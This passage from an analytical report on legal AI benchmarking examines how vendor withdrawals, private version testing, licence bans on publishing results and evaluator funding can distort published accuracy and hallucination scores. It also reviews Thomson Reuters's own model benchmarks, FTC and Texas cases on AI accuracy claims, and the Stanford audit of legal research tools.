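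An invented market shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that vendors' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8, and that every vendor scoring below 65 withdraws. The mean of the published scores is then

70 + 8 × φ(−0.625) / (1 − Φ(−0.625)) ≈ 73.6

where −0.625 is the cut-off expressed in standard deviations from the mean, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and Φ is the share of the curve to its left.

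About 27% of the vendors withdraw, and their average score is about 60. The published average is 3.6 points above the market's, and a buyer who assumed that a missing vendor was typical of the published ones would overestimate its score by more than 13 points. The published scores also have a standard deviation of about 5.8, compared with 8 for the whole market, which makes the market look more uniform than it is.

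The bias depends on why vendors leave. If only half of the vendors scoring below 65 withdraw, the published mean is about 71.5. If vendors withdraw for reasons unrelated to their scores, the mean stays at 70 on average. The February study had too few products, and too little information about the missing ones, to estimate the real effect.

LexisNexis's absence affects statements about the whole group, such as the claim that every AI tool beat the lawyers on summaries. It may also affect who came first, since nobody outside the study knows whether LexisNexis would have scored above or below Harvey. It does not affect the accuracy of Harvey's own score of 94.8% on document questions.

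Letting vendors withdraw after seeing their scores also tends to inflate the individual scores that are published. Suppose a product's true accuracy is 65%, its measured score is typically about 3 points too high or too low (the standard error), and the vendor withdraws if the measured score is below 65%. The vendor then publishes only when the product has been lucky with the questions, and its published score would average about 67.4%. A vendor that had to decide before the test could not benefit from this luck.

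### What buyers infer from silence

Economic theory suggests that buyers should not be misled when vendors opt out of a benchmark or withdraw from it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, buyers will treat silence as a sign of poor quality, and almost every seller will end up disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

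Suppose five vendors have scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and buyers know the range but not who has which score.

1. If all five stay silent, buyers assume that each is average, at 70. The vendors with 80 and 90 gain by publishing.
2. Buyers now know that the silent vendors have 50, 60 or 70, and assume 60. The vendor with 70 publishes.
3. The remaining two look like 55, so the vendor with 60 publishes.
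4. Only the vendor with 50 is left. Buyers can work out its score whether it publishes or not.

A right to withdraw from a legal AI benchmark would do no harm if leaving revealed as much as the score. That requires, among other things, that buyers know the silent vendor has a score. They could know this about LexisNexis in February, because Vals named it as having withdrawn. The October report named no vendor that had withdrawn, and readers learned from LawNext that vLex had. Thomson Reuters never entered the October study, so it had no score to withhold.

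Staying out is therefore safer for a vendor than withdrawing. Readers may assume that a vendor that leaves after seeing its results did badly, but one that never enters can plausibly say it lacked time. Publicising withdrawals helps readers but also gives cautious vendors a reason not to enter. This may be part of why the largest companies were missing in October, though none of them has said so.

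The argument also holds only if buyers reason through its steps, and experiments suggest that many don't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and guessers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, a guesser who hears nothing should guess 1, so senders should reveal any number above 1.

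In practice, senders revealed high numbers and held back many low ones. Guessers knew that silence was a bad sign but still guessed too high. On average, senders correctly expected this and benefited from staying silent. Guessers were too trusting mainly when they did not get repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

Law firms are in much the same position as the players without feedback, because they seldom learn what a withdrawn score was and so can rarely find out whether they were too generous. People seem to make the same mistake outside the laboratory. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (*To Review or Not to Review?*, 2012) studied films that studios had kept from critics before release. These films tended to be worse than average, but they earned more at the US box office than comparable films that critics had seen.

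Buyers can also be wrong to treat a vendor's withdrawal as a sign of low quality. The theory assumes that sellers stay silent only to hide low quality, but vendors sometimes leave tests for other reasons.

### Security companies leave a well-known test

Cybersecurity has a longer history of voluntary testing. MITRE, a US non-profit, has run its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2019. It imitates the methods of real hacking groups and records which attacks each product detects. Techzine counted 30 participating vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

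Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all left the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations before the 2025 round and gave very similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on a security initiative and on product innovation. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (2025) also cited priorities for their engineers. Palo Alto Networks said that its product had achieved 100% technique-level detection in the previous two evaluations. Because the company left after its best results, its departure does not prove that its product was weak.

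Good past results can be a reason to leave, since a company with a perfect record can only match it or do worse. The test was also changing. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE tries to make each round harder and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right" (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). A product manager at another security company, ManageEngine, pointed out that MITRE had started recording the number of alerts in 2024 and added cloud systems in 2025. So a vendor might reasonably have expected its score to fall even if its product had not got worse.

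Clancy also agreed with the vendors that taking part required a lot of staff time, and admitted that MITRE had let its annual forum for planning the test with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater", saying that companies spent heavily on publicity rather than security. Microsoft had used its results to promote its product as late as December 2024, six months before it withdrew.

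At least one of the three, Palo Alto Networks, was still willing to be tested elsewhere. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September 2026 that it had joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British company SE Labs, as had CrowdStrike, Broadcom, Fortinet and Sophos. Analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester will be able to examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, which it expects to do in January 2027. A company that moves to another test still accepts some scrutiny, although it may be choosing the test that suits it best.

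Some testers have a policy of not naming products that fail. When AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing company, announced the results of a detection test in May 2026, it named nine certified products and stated that "Only certified products are publicly listed". It didn't say how many products it had tested, so readers couldn't tell whether nine of ten had passed or nine of thirty. In September the company reported on a different test in *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). It again didn't name the products that failed, but it disclosed that 11 of 14 had passed. Buyers still can't tell which three failed, but they can see that most products passed, which makes a certificate fairly weak evidence that a product is better than its rivals.

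### Leaderboards that need no consent

Vectara picks the models for its hallucination leaderboard itself. It doesn't need the developers' help, because it can buy access to their models or download them, then have them summarise articles. Google could not withdraw Gemini 3 Pro when Vectara reported a hallucination rate of 13.6%. The leaderboard therefore avoids the bias that comes from vendors removing poor scores. Readers must still trust Vectara's choice of models, which has included some of its own, but selective choices are less likely to distort a list of more than 100 models than a list of four.

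Vals could not simply copy this approach because the finished products it tests are harder to obtain than a general-purpose model. Vendors sell them to law firms under contract, often with a database attached.

A public leaderboard can still let companies select their own scores, as the dispute over Chatbot Arena shows. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated d points above another should win a share of their contests equal to

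1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time and a lead of 17 points to about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model under false names, and that only the version they released then appeared on the leaderboard. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

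Choosing the best of many versions raises the expected score even if the versions are equally good, because voters will favor some by chance. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores of 1069 and 1052 had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

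#### How much choosing the best is worth

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. If the ratings of N versions vary with a standard deviation of s, the best of them will on average exceed the mean by about 1.5 × s for 10 versions, 1.9 × s for 20 and 2 × s for 27. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and, elsewhere in the paper, about 50 points from 20 versions. The first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena has the better case on this point. It replied that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily and that it did not come from Arena data.

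LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The gain is larger when each version has fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical models would appear about 20 points better than it was.

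New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck but leave the part that comes from real differences between the versions. LMArena sees nothing wrong with the latter, since it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version Arena voters like most may not be the most accurate. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's initial reply skipped the main issue. He argued that letting companies submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the top scorer encourages them to game the site and deprives readers of useful information about how well each company is doing.

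LMArena also denied any favouritism. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine such models in 2025. Singh and colleagues maintain that only some providers knew they could test many versions at once. Both could be right if the public policy was not explicit on this point. LMArena promised to make it explicit.

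Companies that enter more versions also collect more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this result does not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the Arena's, but that match was found for ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

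Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena agreed to a weaker rule, under which it will label a released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel. LMArena's September 2025 policy still restricts the leaderboard to generally available models, so the scores of unreleased versions do not appear on it (LMArena, 2025).

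In the Vals studies, each vendor entered a product without seeing the questions and could only accept the score or withdraw. This left vendors much less room to select a favorable result than if they could enter 27 versions and keep the best.

### Contracts that forbid publication

A vendor can also suppress unwelcome results by forbidding customers to publish them. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, developed a database benchmark with two colleagues and published results for several products, including Oracle's. According to eWEEK, that episode led to "DeWitt clauses", the industry's name for licence terms that ban the publication of test results.

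Such clauses are still in use. An Oracle licence for state and local governments, available from the reseller DLT, forbids customers to publish benchmark results without Oracle's written consent. A licence for federal customers contains a similar ban (DLT, 2025). These clauses create a worse selection problem than the Vals rules. Vals disclosed in February that LexisNexis had withdrawn, but if a vendor refuses to let a customer publish a test, other buyers may never learn that it took place.

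Vendors say the clauses protect them from rigged or incompetent comparisons, and a competitor can indeed easily make a database look slow by configuring it badly. Curated SQL, a database blog, argues that testers should instead publish their configuration so that others can check it. Databricks, a data company, took a similar view when it removed the clause from its own terms and urged the industry to do the same.

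Amazon's cloud business tried a different approach, making customers agree that Amazon could test their products and publish the results, whatever the customers' own terms said. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) raises the possibility that this would let Amazon respond to competitors that publish benchmarks while banning others from doing so. Law librarians who subscribe to a product don't have Amazon's power, so the approach would not help them.

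In legal AI, usage limits can obstruct testing even without a ban on publication, as LexisNexis's ban on automated querying did. The usage limits in Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) forbid automated scraping of the product's answers, so a firm that wanted to run several hundred questions might have to copy the answers by hand or ask Harvey for permission. The limits do not forbid customers to publish test results, although customers must also follow a separate acceptable use policy. A free trial is an even less secure basis for a test, because Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service* (2026) let the company end any trial by giving notice, or immediately if it believes the user is not acting in good faith.

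## Who owns and pays for the tests, and how results are advertised

Vectara sells the grader it uses for its leaderboard, Vals earns fees from some of the companies it evaluates, and Thomson Reuters sells the products it scores on its own tests. These financial interests suggest where to look for errors, though they don't in themselves make the scores wrong.

### Vectara's interest in high rates

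Vectara's detector and correction product are worth more to customers if models hallucinate often. A buyer who saw the low rates on the old leaderboard could reasonably have decided that a good model needed no extra protection. The higher rates Vectara reported on the new leaderboard make both products easier to sell.

Vectara had a good reason to make the test harder, since the old scores had bunched together, and there is no evidence that it did so to boost sales. But Vectara chose the articles, the prompt and the cut-off, and each of these can raise or lower every model's hallucination rate at once. Its commercial interest is therefore more of a reason to be cautious about how high the rates are overall than about whether Google's model beats OpenAI's.

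Vectara does have a stake in where its own models rank. In the August 2025 list that Ecosyste.ms preserves, its Mockingbird-2-Echo ranked fifth, with about seven of 831 summaries flagged, compared with about 12 for GPT-4o. A company that owns the grader can run it on each version of a model and keep the one that scores best, but that version may make mistakes the grader misses. There is no evidence that Vectara did this. Other developers could have tried something similar with the free version of HHEM, but it is much weaker than the version used for the ranking. People could find out whether Mockingbird makes mistakes the grader misses by checking a sample of its summaries.

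### Vals and its paying customers

Vals doesn't build AI models. 8VC, a venture firm that invested in it, stresses this in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, describing Vals's scores as "produced by a party with no model to sell". According to the same post, AI developers use Vals to see how their models perform on real work, and other businesses use it to decide what to deploy. Vals therefore serves developers that want high scores as well as businesses that want accurate ones.

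In August 2026, Vals raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) called the company "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence" and reported that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. Krishnan complained that AI developers often produce or run the new benchmarks themselves.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and had also led an investment in Harvey in December 2025, so Vals's lead investor profits if a product that Vals has tested sells well. The two legal reports came out before either deal, so this can't have affected them, but readers of any later report on Harvey should know about it.

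Vals charges companies to evaluate them. According to Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar* (2026), Krishnan compares this to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, the US university admissions test. The comparison is fair up to a point, since the fee doesn't buy students a better mark.

So many students take the SAT that the College Board doesn't depend on any one of them, but Vals's market has only a handful of leading AI developers and a limited number of large legal vendors, so losing one big customer could hurt it. The SAT also shares a weakness with Vals's legal reports, because students who take it several times can often choose which scores a university sees, much as vendors could withdraw a result from the reports.

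#### What happened when borrowers paid for ratings

Vals's investors instead compare the company to Moody's and S&P, which rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Investing in Vals*). The agencies are a closer match than the SAT, because large borrowers pay them repeatedly. The comparison is also less reassuring, because the agencies are the standard example of what can go wrong when the rated party pays.

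Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for example on bonds likely to bring in larger fees.

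Vals has less discretion than a rating agency, because a rating is a forecast, while Vals compares answers with a key that law firms wrote. In October 2025 its graders also did not see the products' names, so favouring one customer would have been difficult.

Favouring vendors as a group would be easier and could happen unintentionally. In February Vals gave failing scores a second review but described no such review for passes. Reviewing only failures can raise scores but never lower them. A company whose customers complain about unfair failures, and never about undeserved passes, could easily adopt such a rule in good faith. The private test sets that protect Vals's newer benchmarks from cheating also make such leniency harder for outsiders to detect.

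Vals disclosed that at least one participant was a customer. The disclosure would have been more useful if it had named each customer and given approximate fees, because readers could then have compared the scores of customers and non-customers.

Vals also publishes reports on individual products. Buyers can use the scores in these reports and disregard the praise, which can sound like advertising. In its report on CoCounsel, Vals praises medium-length answers for "striking an optimal balance between comprehensiveness and conciseness" and lists integration with other Thomson Reuters products as a strength, although the February study didn't test integration.

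### CoCoBench

Thomson Reuters tests CoCounsel on CoCoBench, a collection of assignments written by lawyers. In May 2026 Alexander said it had "hundreds" of tasks, with a fixed core for tracking performance over time. In June Hron (2026), the company's chief technology officer, said in *The Next Phase of Professional AI Is Here* that it had more than 1,000. More than 100 legal experts have contributed, and lawyers and engineers have worked on it for over 15,000 hours.

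Each task has a request in a practitioner's words, supporting documents and a model answer. In one, written by a former antitrust partner at Kirkland & Ellis, a client has just received an antitrust complaint. The system gets only the complaint and must pick out the important facts, research the law on each claim and defence, and write a memo for the client. A litigator would recognise this assignment, and it demands much more than any single question in the Vals studies.

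CoCoBench also grades citations in more detail than Vals did. Its automated grader distinguishes between claims that are properly supported, lack a citation, rest on bad reasoning, cite an invented authority, or cite a real authority that doesn't support them. Vals's October rubric could give the same mark for an invented case and a missing citation. After CoCoBench's automated grading, lawyers review some of the answers for correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for professional use.

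#### Fifty tasks

In August, Alexander announced the results of one such review. Experienced lawyers examined CoCounsel's answers to 50 complex tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average. CoCounsel finished every task in under eight minutes. The reviewers judged its answer stronger than the expert's model answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

If those judgements are sound, the result is impressive. But the 40% figure comes from only 50 tasks, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. Alexander doesn't describe the other 60%, where CoCounsel's answers may have been as good as the expert's, slightly worse, or in some cases unusable. The announcement also doesn't give the number of invented or misused authorities, although CoCoBench is designed to count them.

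The 45-fold difference in speed, six hours against eight minutes, should also be treated with caution, because the six hours is an estimate and the eight minutes excludes the time a lawyer would need to check the memo.

In May, Alexander promised that the next post would cover how different approaches to legal AI perform on such work. The August post ends with the claim that "the leaderboard changes" when testers use realistic legal tasks, but it gives no score for any other product.

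A fair comparison with rivals would be hard to run in any case. The person who wrote the antitrust task is now an editor at Practical Law, Thomson Reuters's library of legal guidance, which CoCounsel draws on when it writes. Alexander presents this overlap as a strength because the same expertise shapes the content, the product, the tasks and the grading criteria. But an answer based on Practical Law may also resemble the model answer in structure and emphasis more closely than an equally good answer based on other sources would. This problem affects the 40% result less, because reviewers could prefer CoCounsel's answer to the model answer, though they still applied Thomson Reuters's criteria.

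### The Thomson benchmarks

Thomson Reuters has also built its own language model, Thomson, by further training an open model from the Chinese developer Qwen, partly on Thomson Reuters' legal content. Hron and Schwarz (2026) published the first scores on 31 July in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*. The table gives them as percentages, with the best score in each row in bold.

| Benchmark | Thomson | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
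|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford LegalBench | 82.3 | **84.3** | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| PRBench Legal Hard | **35.2** | 29.3 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 85.7 | 55.5 | **86.9** | 78.1 |
| Instruction following | **91.4** | 84.8 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Reasoning | 68.4 | **74.8** | 73.7 | 58.9 |
| Coding | 39.9 | 50.0 | **59.8** | 41.4 |
| Long documents | **75.3** | 75.0 | 74.1 | 70.3 |

Hron and Schwarz summed up the results with the line "Thomson Matches the Best. And Beats the Rest." The scores are good for a model that cost far less to develop than its rivals. But Thomson led only three of the seven rows, and the four models did not run under the same conditions. Gemini and Opus used their reasoning modes, but GPT-5.5 did not, and Thomson used an additional method called test-time scaling.

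A longer technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), followed in August and describes the method. The model writes three answers to the same question, then reads them and writes a final one. This costs roughly four times as much as answering once.

#### How much the extra help mattered

Bob Ambrogi, writing for the blog LawSites, asked Hron about the unequal conditions. Hron replied that test-time scaling had raised Thomson's overall average only from 0.787 to 0.789, and that the conclusions would not have materially changed without it.

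That is a good answer about the average but not about PRBench Legal Hard, a set of difficult professional questions that graders mark against experts' checklists. Chen, Parker and colleagues report that Thomson scores 31.6% there when it answers once, almost level with Opus and 1.7 points behind GPT-5.5. So test-time scaling seems to have moved Thomson from second place to first on the legal test the company now advertises most prominently.

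The lead on long documents is also fragile, because it is only 0.3 points and Thomson Reuters wrote some of the tests behind it. In the August results, another model, GLM-5.2, took first place with 75.9%. The lead on instruction following is larger and more convincing, although the developers had used samples from both of the tests behind it to monitor Thomson during training.

The absence of results for GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode is harder to assess. Hron told Ambrogi that those runs had taken too long to finish before publication, that early results suggested a gain but not a dramatic one, and that the company planned to include them in the technical report. The overall ranking in that report still lists GPT-5.5 only in non-reasoning mode, and the main table, which covers reasoning models, includes the older GPT-5.4 instead.

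GPT-5.4's scores give only a rough idea of what reasoning might add to GPT-5.5, because the two are different models. GPT-5.4 scored 71.6% on the reasoning tests, well above GPT-5.5's 58.9% and also above Thomson, but one to two points below GPT-5.5 on the three legal tests. The missing reasoning mode probably made GPT-5.5 look much worse at scientific and academic problems, but there is little sign that it changed the legal comparison.

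### Westlaw against the open web

The July announcement included a second test, which is more relevant to hallucination. Thomson Reuters's legal experts wrote 53 research questions. Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law to answer them, while its rivals could search the web with the Brave search engine. Thomson came first on both completeness and factuality.

Ambrogi pointed out that this compares sources more than models. A system that can search a professional legal database should beat one that has to find the law on the open web, whichever model each uses. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between CoCounsel and an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't show that Thomson is the better model.

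The two measures are worth understanding. For completeness, an LLM judge checks an answer against a list of required points. For factuality, LLMs split the answer into separate claims, and a judge decides whether the cited sources support each one. A supported claim scores 1, a partly supported claim 0.5 and an unsupported claim 0. The factuality score is the average:

factuality = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

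"Factuality" here means support from a cited source, so a true claim without a supporting source scores 0. The measure also puts web search at a small disadvantage because graders leave out cited sources they cannot open, and this happens more often with web pages than with the company's own databases. Chen, Parker and colleagues argue that the model couldn't have read those pages either, which is reasonable but won't always be true.

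#### The same sources for everyone

Ambrogi asked what happened when the rivals could search Thomson Reuters's content too. Hron replied that the company had tested this in a simpler system than CoCounsel. The four models' overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one rival did better.

Hron didn't name that rival, but it appears to be Opus 4.8, which has matching figures in the August report for legal research, where every model ran in the same system.

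| Model | Factuality | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 (the model Thomson Reuters started from) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With only 53 questions, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Hron fairly concludes that Thomson is broadly competitive under equal conditions. The extra training made Thomson's answers more complete, but it doesn't seem to have made its citations more reliable, since the Qwen model had a slightly higher factuality score before that training.

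The overall scores also make the models look better, and closer together, than the two main measures do. Relevance and internal consistency make up a quarter of the overall score, and all five models scored at least 0.98 on both. Without them, Thomson's overall score of 0.89 would be about 0.85.

Thomson Reuters's factuality score of 0.83 means that it lost 17 points out of 100. If it lost all of those points to unsupported claims, 17% of its claims had no support in the cited sources. If it lost them all to partly supported claims, 34% had only partial support. A lawyer could use that range to decide how carefully to check a research memo, and Thomson Reuters deserves credit for publishing the figures behind it. But LLMs did the grading, so the range includes their mistakes.

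#### What lawyers preferred

Chen, Parker and colleagues also had 35 attorney editors compare answers side by side without knowing which system had written them. The editors wrote their own questions, 2,009 of them legal. Thomson had legal databases and a news feed, while its five rivals had web search. On the legal questions, the editors preferred Thomson's answers in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival's in 26% to 33%.

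The editors did not find Thomson's answers much more accurate. Its scores for legal soundness ranged from 2.4 points above a rival's to 1.2 points below. Its advantage was largest in completeness (5 to 10 points) and usefulness (6 to 9 points). The blinding may also have been imperfect, because editors who know Westlaw could probably recognise an answer full of Westlaw citations.

Another comparison casts some doubt on whether preferences reflect the value of good sources at all. On legal questions, the editors preferred the full Thomson system to a version with only news search by 57% to 24%, but to a version labelled "model only" by just 41% to 40%. If that version really had no access to legal databases, the lawyers showed almost no preference for answers from the system that did. Checking the citations would measure more directly what the databases add.

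### What a vendor's own test is good for

A vendor can test things that outsiders can't. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe 20 internal benchmarks with more than 11,000 items. One tests whether the model refuses to rely on an overruled case when the user insists on it. Another tests whether the model detects that a question lacks a necessary fact, such as the jurisdiction. Legal research often goes wrong in these ways, and the questions in the Vals studies hardly covered them.

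Thomson Reuters also freezes each set of questions and its scoring rules under a version number, and compares scores only within the same version. A test like this is well suited to checking whether a new release of a product is better than the last one. An engineer who sees that misattributed citations have doubled since the last release can act on it, even if the absolute rate is somewhat wrong.

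Chen, Parker and colleagues argue that a private benchmark is "immune" to contamination because it cannot appear in any external training data. This keeps other companies' models from training on the test, but the vendor's own model can still become tuned to it. Developers who consult the same test before every release will tend to keep the changes that raise the score, so after enough releases the score can improve faster than the product does. Other vendors that build their own tests face the same risk, which they could reduce by reserving some questions that the product team never sees.

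Releasing a sample of a private test can also make it more credible. Former lawyers at large firms wrote the tasks in Harvey's BigLaw Bench, each with a prompt, a marking scheme and, where needed, documents. The full set is private, but *JudgmentBench* (2026) released 30 of the tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. Outsiders can now judge whether those tasks are realistic and the marking is fair, though they can't tell from 30 tasks how the rest of the set was built.

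A good score is also stronger evidence when it comes from a competitor's test. Thomson scored 85.7% on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, just behind Opus. That is better evidence of its ability than a win on CoCoBench would be, because Thomson Reuters didn't write the tasks and Harvey has no reason to help Thomson Reuters.

### How scores turn into slogans

Advertisements usually leave out the conditions of a test. On its product page, Thomson Reuters advertises its model Thomson as "#1 on the hardest legal benchmark" and gives the PRBench score of 0.352. The July results support the claim that Thomson beat every model tested. But a reader might not realise that this score is only about a third of the available marks, or that Thomson apparently needed several attempts per question to beat a rival running without its reasoning mode.

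The word "independent" can also mislead. Alexi described its performance in the October Vals study as "independently validated". That is partly right, because Vals chose the graders and law firms wrote the questions. But Alexi had agreed to take part and could have withdrawn its score, which a reader would not expect of an independent validation. Alexi's accuracy of 80% also doesn't show that the product is reliable, since a lawyer would still have to find the wrong answers.

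Thomson Reuters likewise promotes CoCounsel as proof that measurable performance is "here", in an article that recommends independent benchmarks to law firms. CoCounsel had the highest overall average in the February study, but an advertisement saying so would mislead unless it added that vendors had entered their products in different tasks.

### What the law requires of an accuracy claim

In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects more of an advertiser that mentions its evidence, so a company that advertises what "tests show" must have tests that support the claim.

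The best-known case about hallucination rates involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for staff at at least four large Texas hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would either explain what the figure meant and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings.

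A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 is extremely hard to establish. If a test finds no errors in n summaries, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To support the claim, a company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination, and a grader that would have caught one. The definition of "severe" matters just as much, because a company can lower the reported rate by counting fewer errors as severe.

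The FTC has since acted on similar claims. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalized in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and bars it from making such claims without evidence. Two months later the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for its AI-text detector. The FTC cited independent testing that put the detector's accuracy on general text at 53%. Workado had offered it for many kinds of writing, although the underlying model was trained only on academic text.

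The Workado case is more instructive for legal AI because the problem arose in moving from one kind of material to another. A vendor would take a similar risk if it advertised a high score on questions about supplied contracts as its accuracy in legal research. Stating the task beside the score would remove much of that risk.

Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. Courts usually dismiss vague boasts as puffery, and "among the world's best" might well qualify. Claims that rest on tests are easier to challenge. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a federal appeals court held that when an advertisement relies on tests, a competitor can win by showing that the tests don't establish what the advertisement says they do. The competitor doesn't have to prove that the product claim itself is false.

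## What independent audits do differently, and what they found

Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools in spring 2024 without letting vendors choose the questions, mark the answers or decide whether to release the scores. They wanted to know whether searching a legal database had eliminated hallucination, as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had implied in their advertising. Both companies have since changed their products, so the rates the team found are out of date. Lawyers and researchers still quote them, mainly because there are few newer results to replace them.

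### The Stanford test

The team registered its 202 questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them. Registration stops researchers from trying hundreds of questions and reporting only the ones a product gets wrong. The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?" and problems from a bar exam course
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree
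- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise

The team slightly reworded 15 of the queries after registering them. Excluding those 15 lowers Westlaw's hallucination rate only from 33% to 31% and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to 16%.

Besides Lexis+ AI, the team tested two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of how-to guides for lawyers. For comparison, the team also put the questions to GPT-4, which had no database to search and was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction probably encouraged guessing, so the comparison may make the legal tools look better than they should.

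Graders sorted the answers into three classes. An accurate answer was correct and cited sources that supported it. An incomplete one either failed to answer or made a correct statement without a citation. Any other answer counted as hallucinated, even if its only fault was one false statement that didn't matter to the question.

One of three graders marked each answer. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, re-marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 41, or 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good for work of this kind, though with only 48 answers the true rate of agreement could be from about 73% to 93%.

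The percentages and intervals below come from the team's published counts.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated (95% interval) | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% (12–23%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% (27–39%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% (12–23%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% (36–50%) | 47% |

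Even the lower ends of these intervals are far from zero, so the study refutes the broad claim that these tools had solved hallucination. It also supports ranking Lexis+ AI above Westlaw's tool, because the 16-point gap in their hallucination rates is about twice its margin of error.

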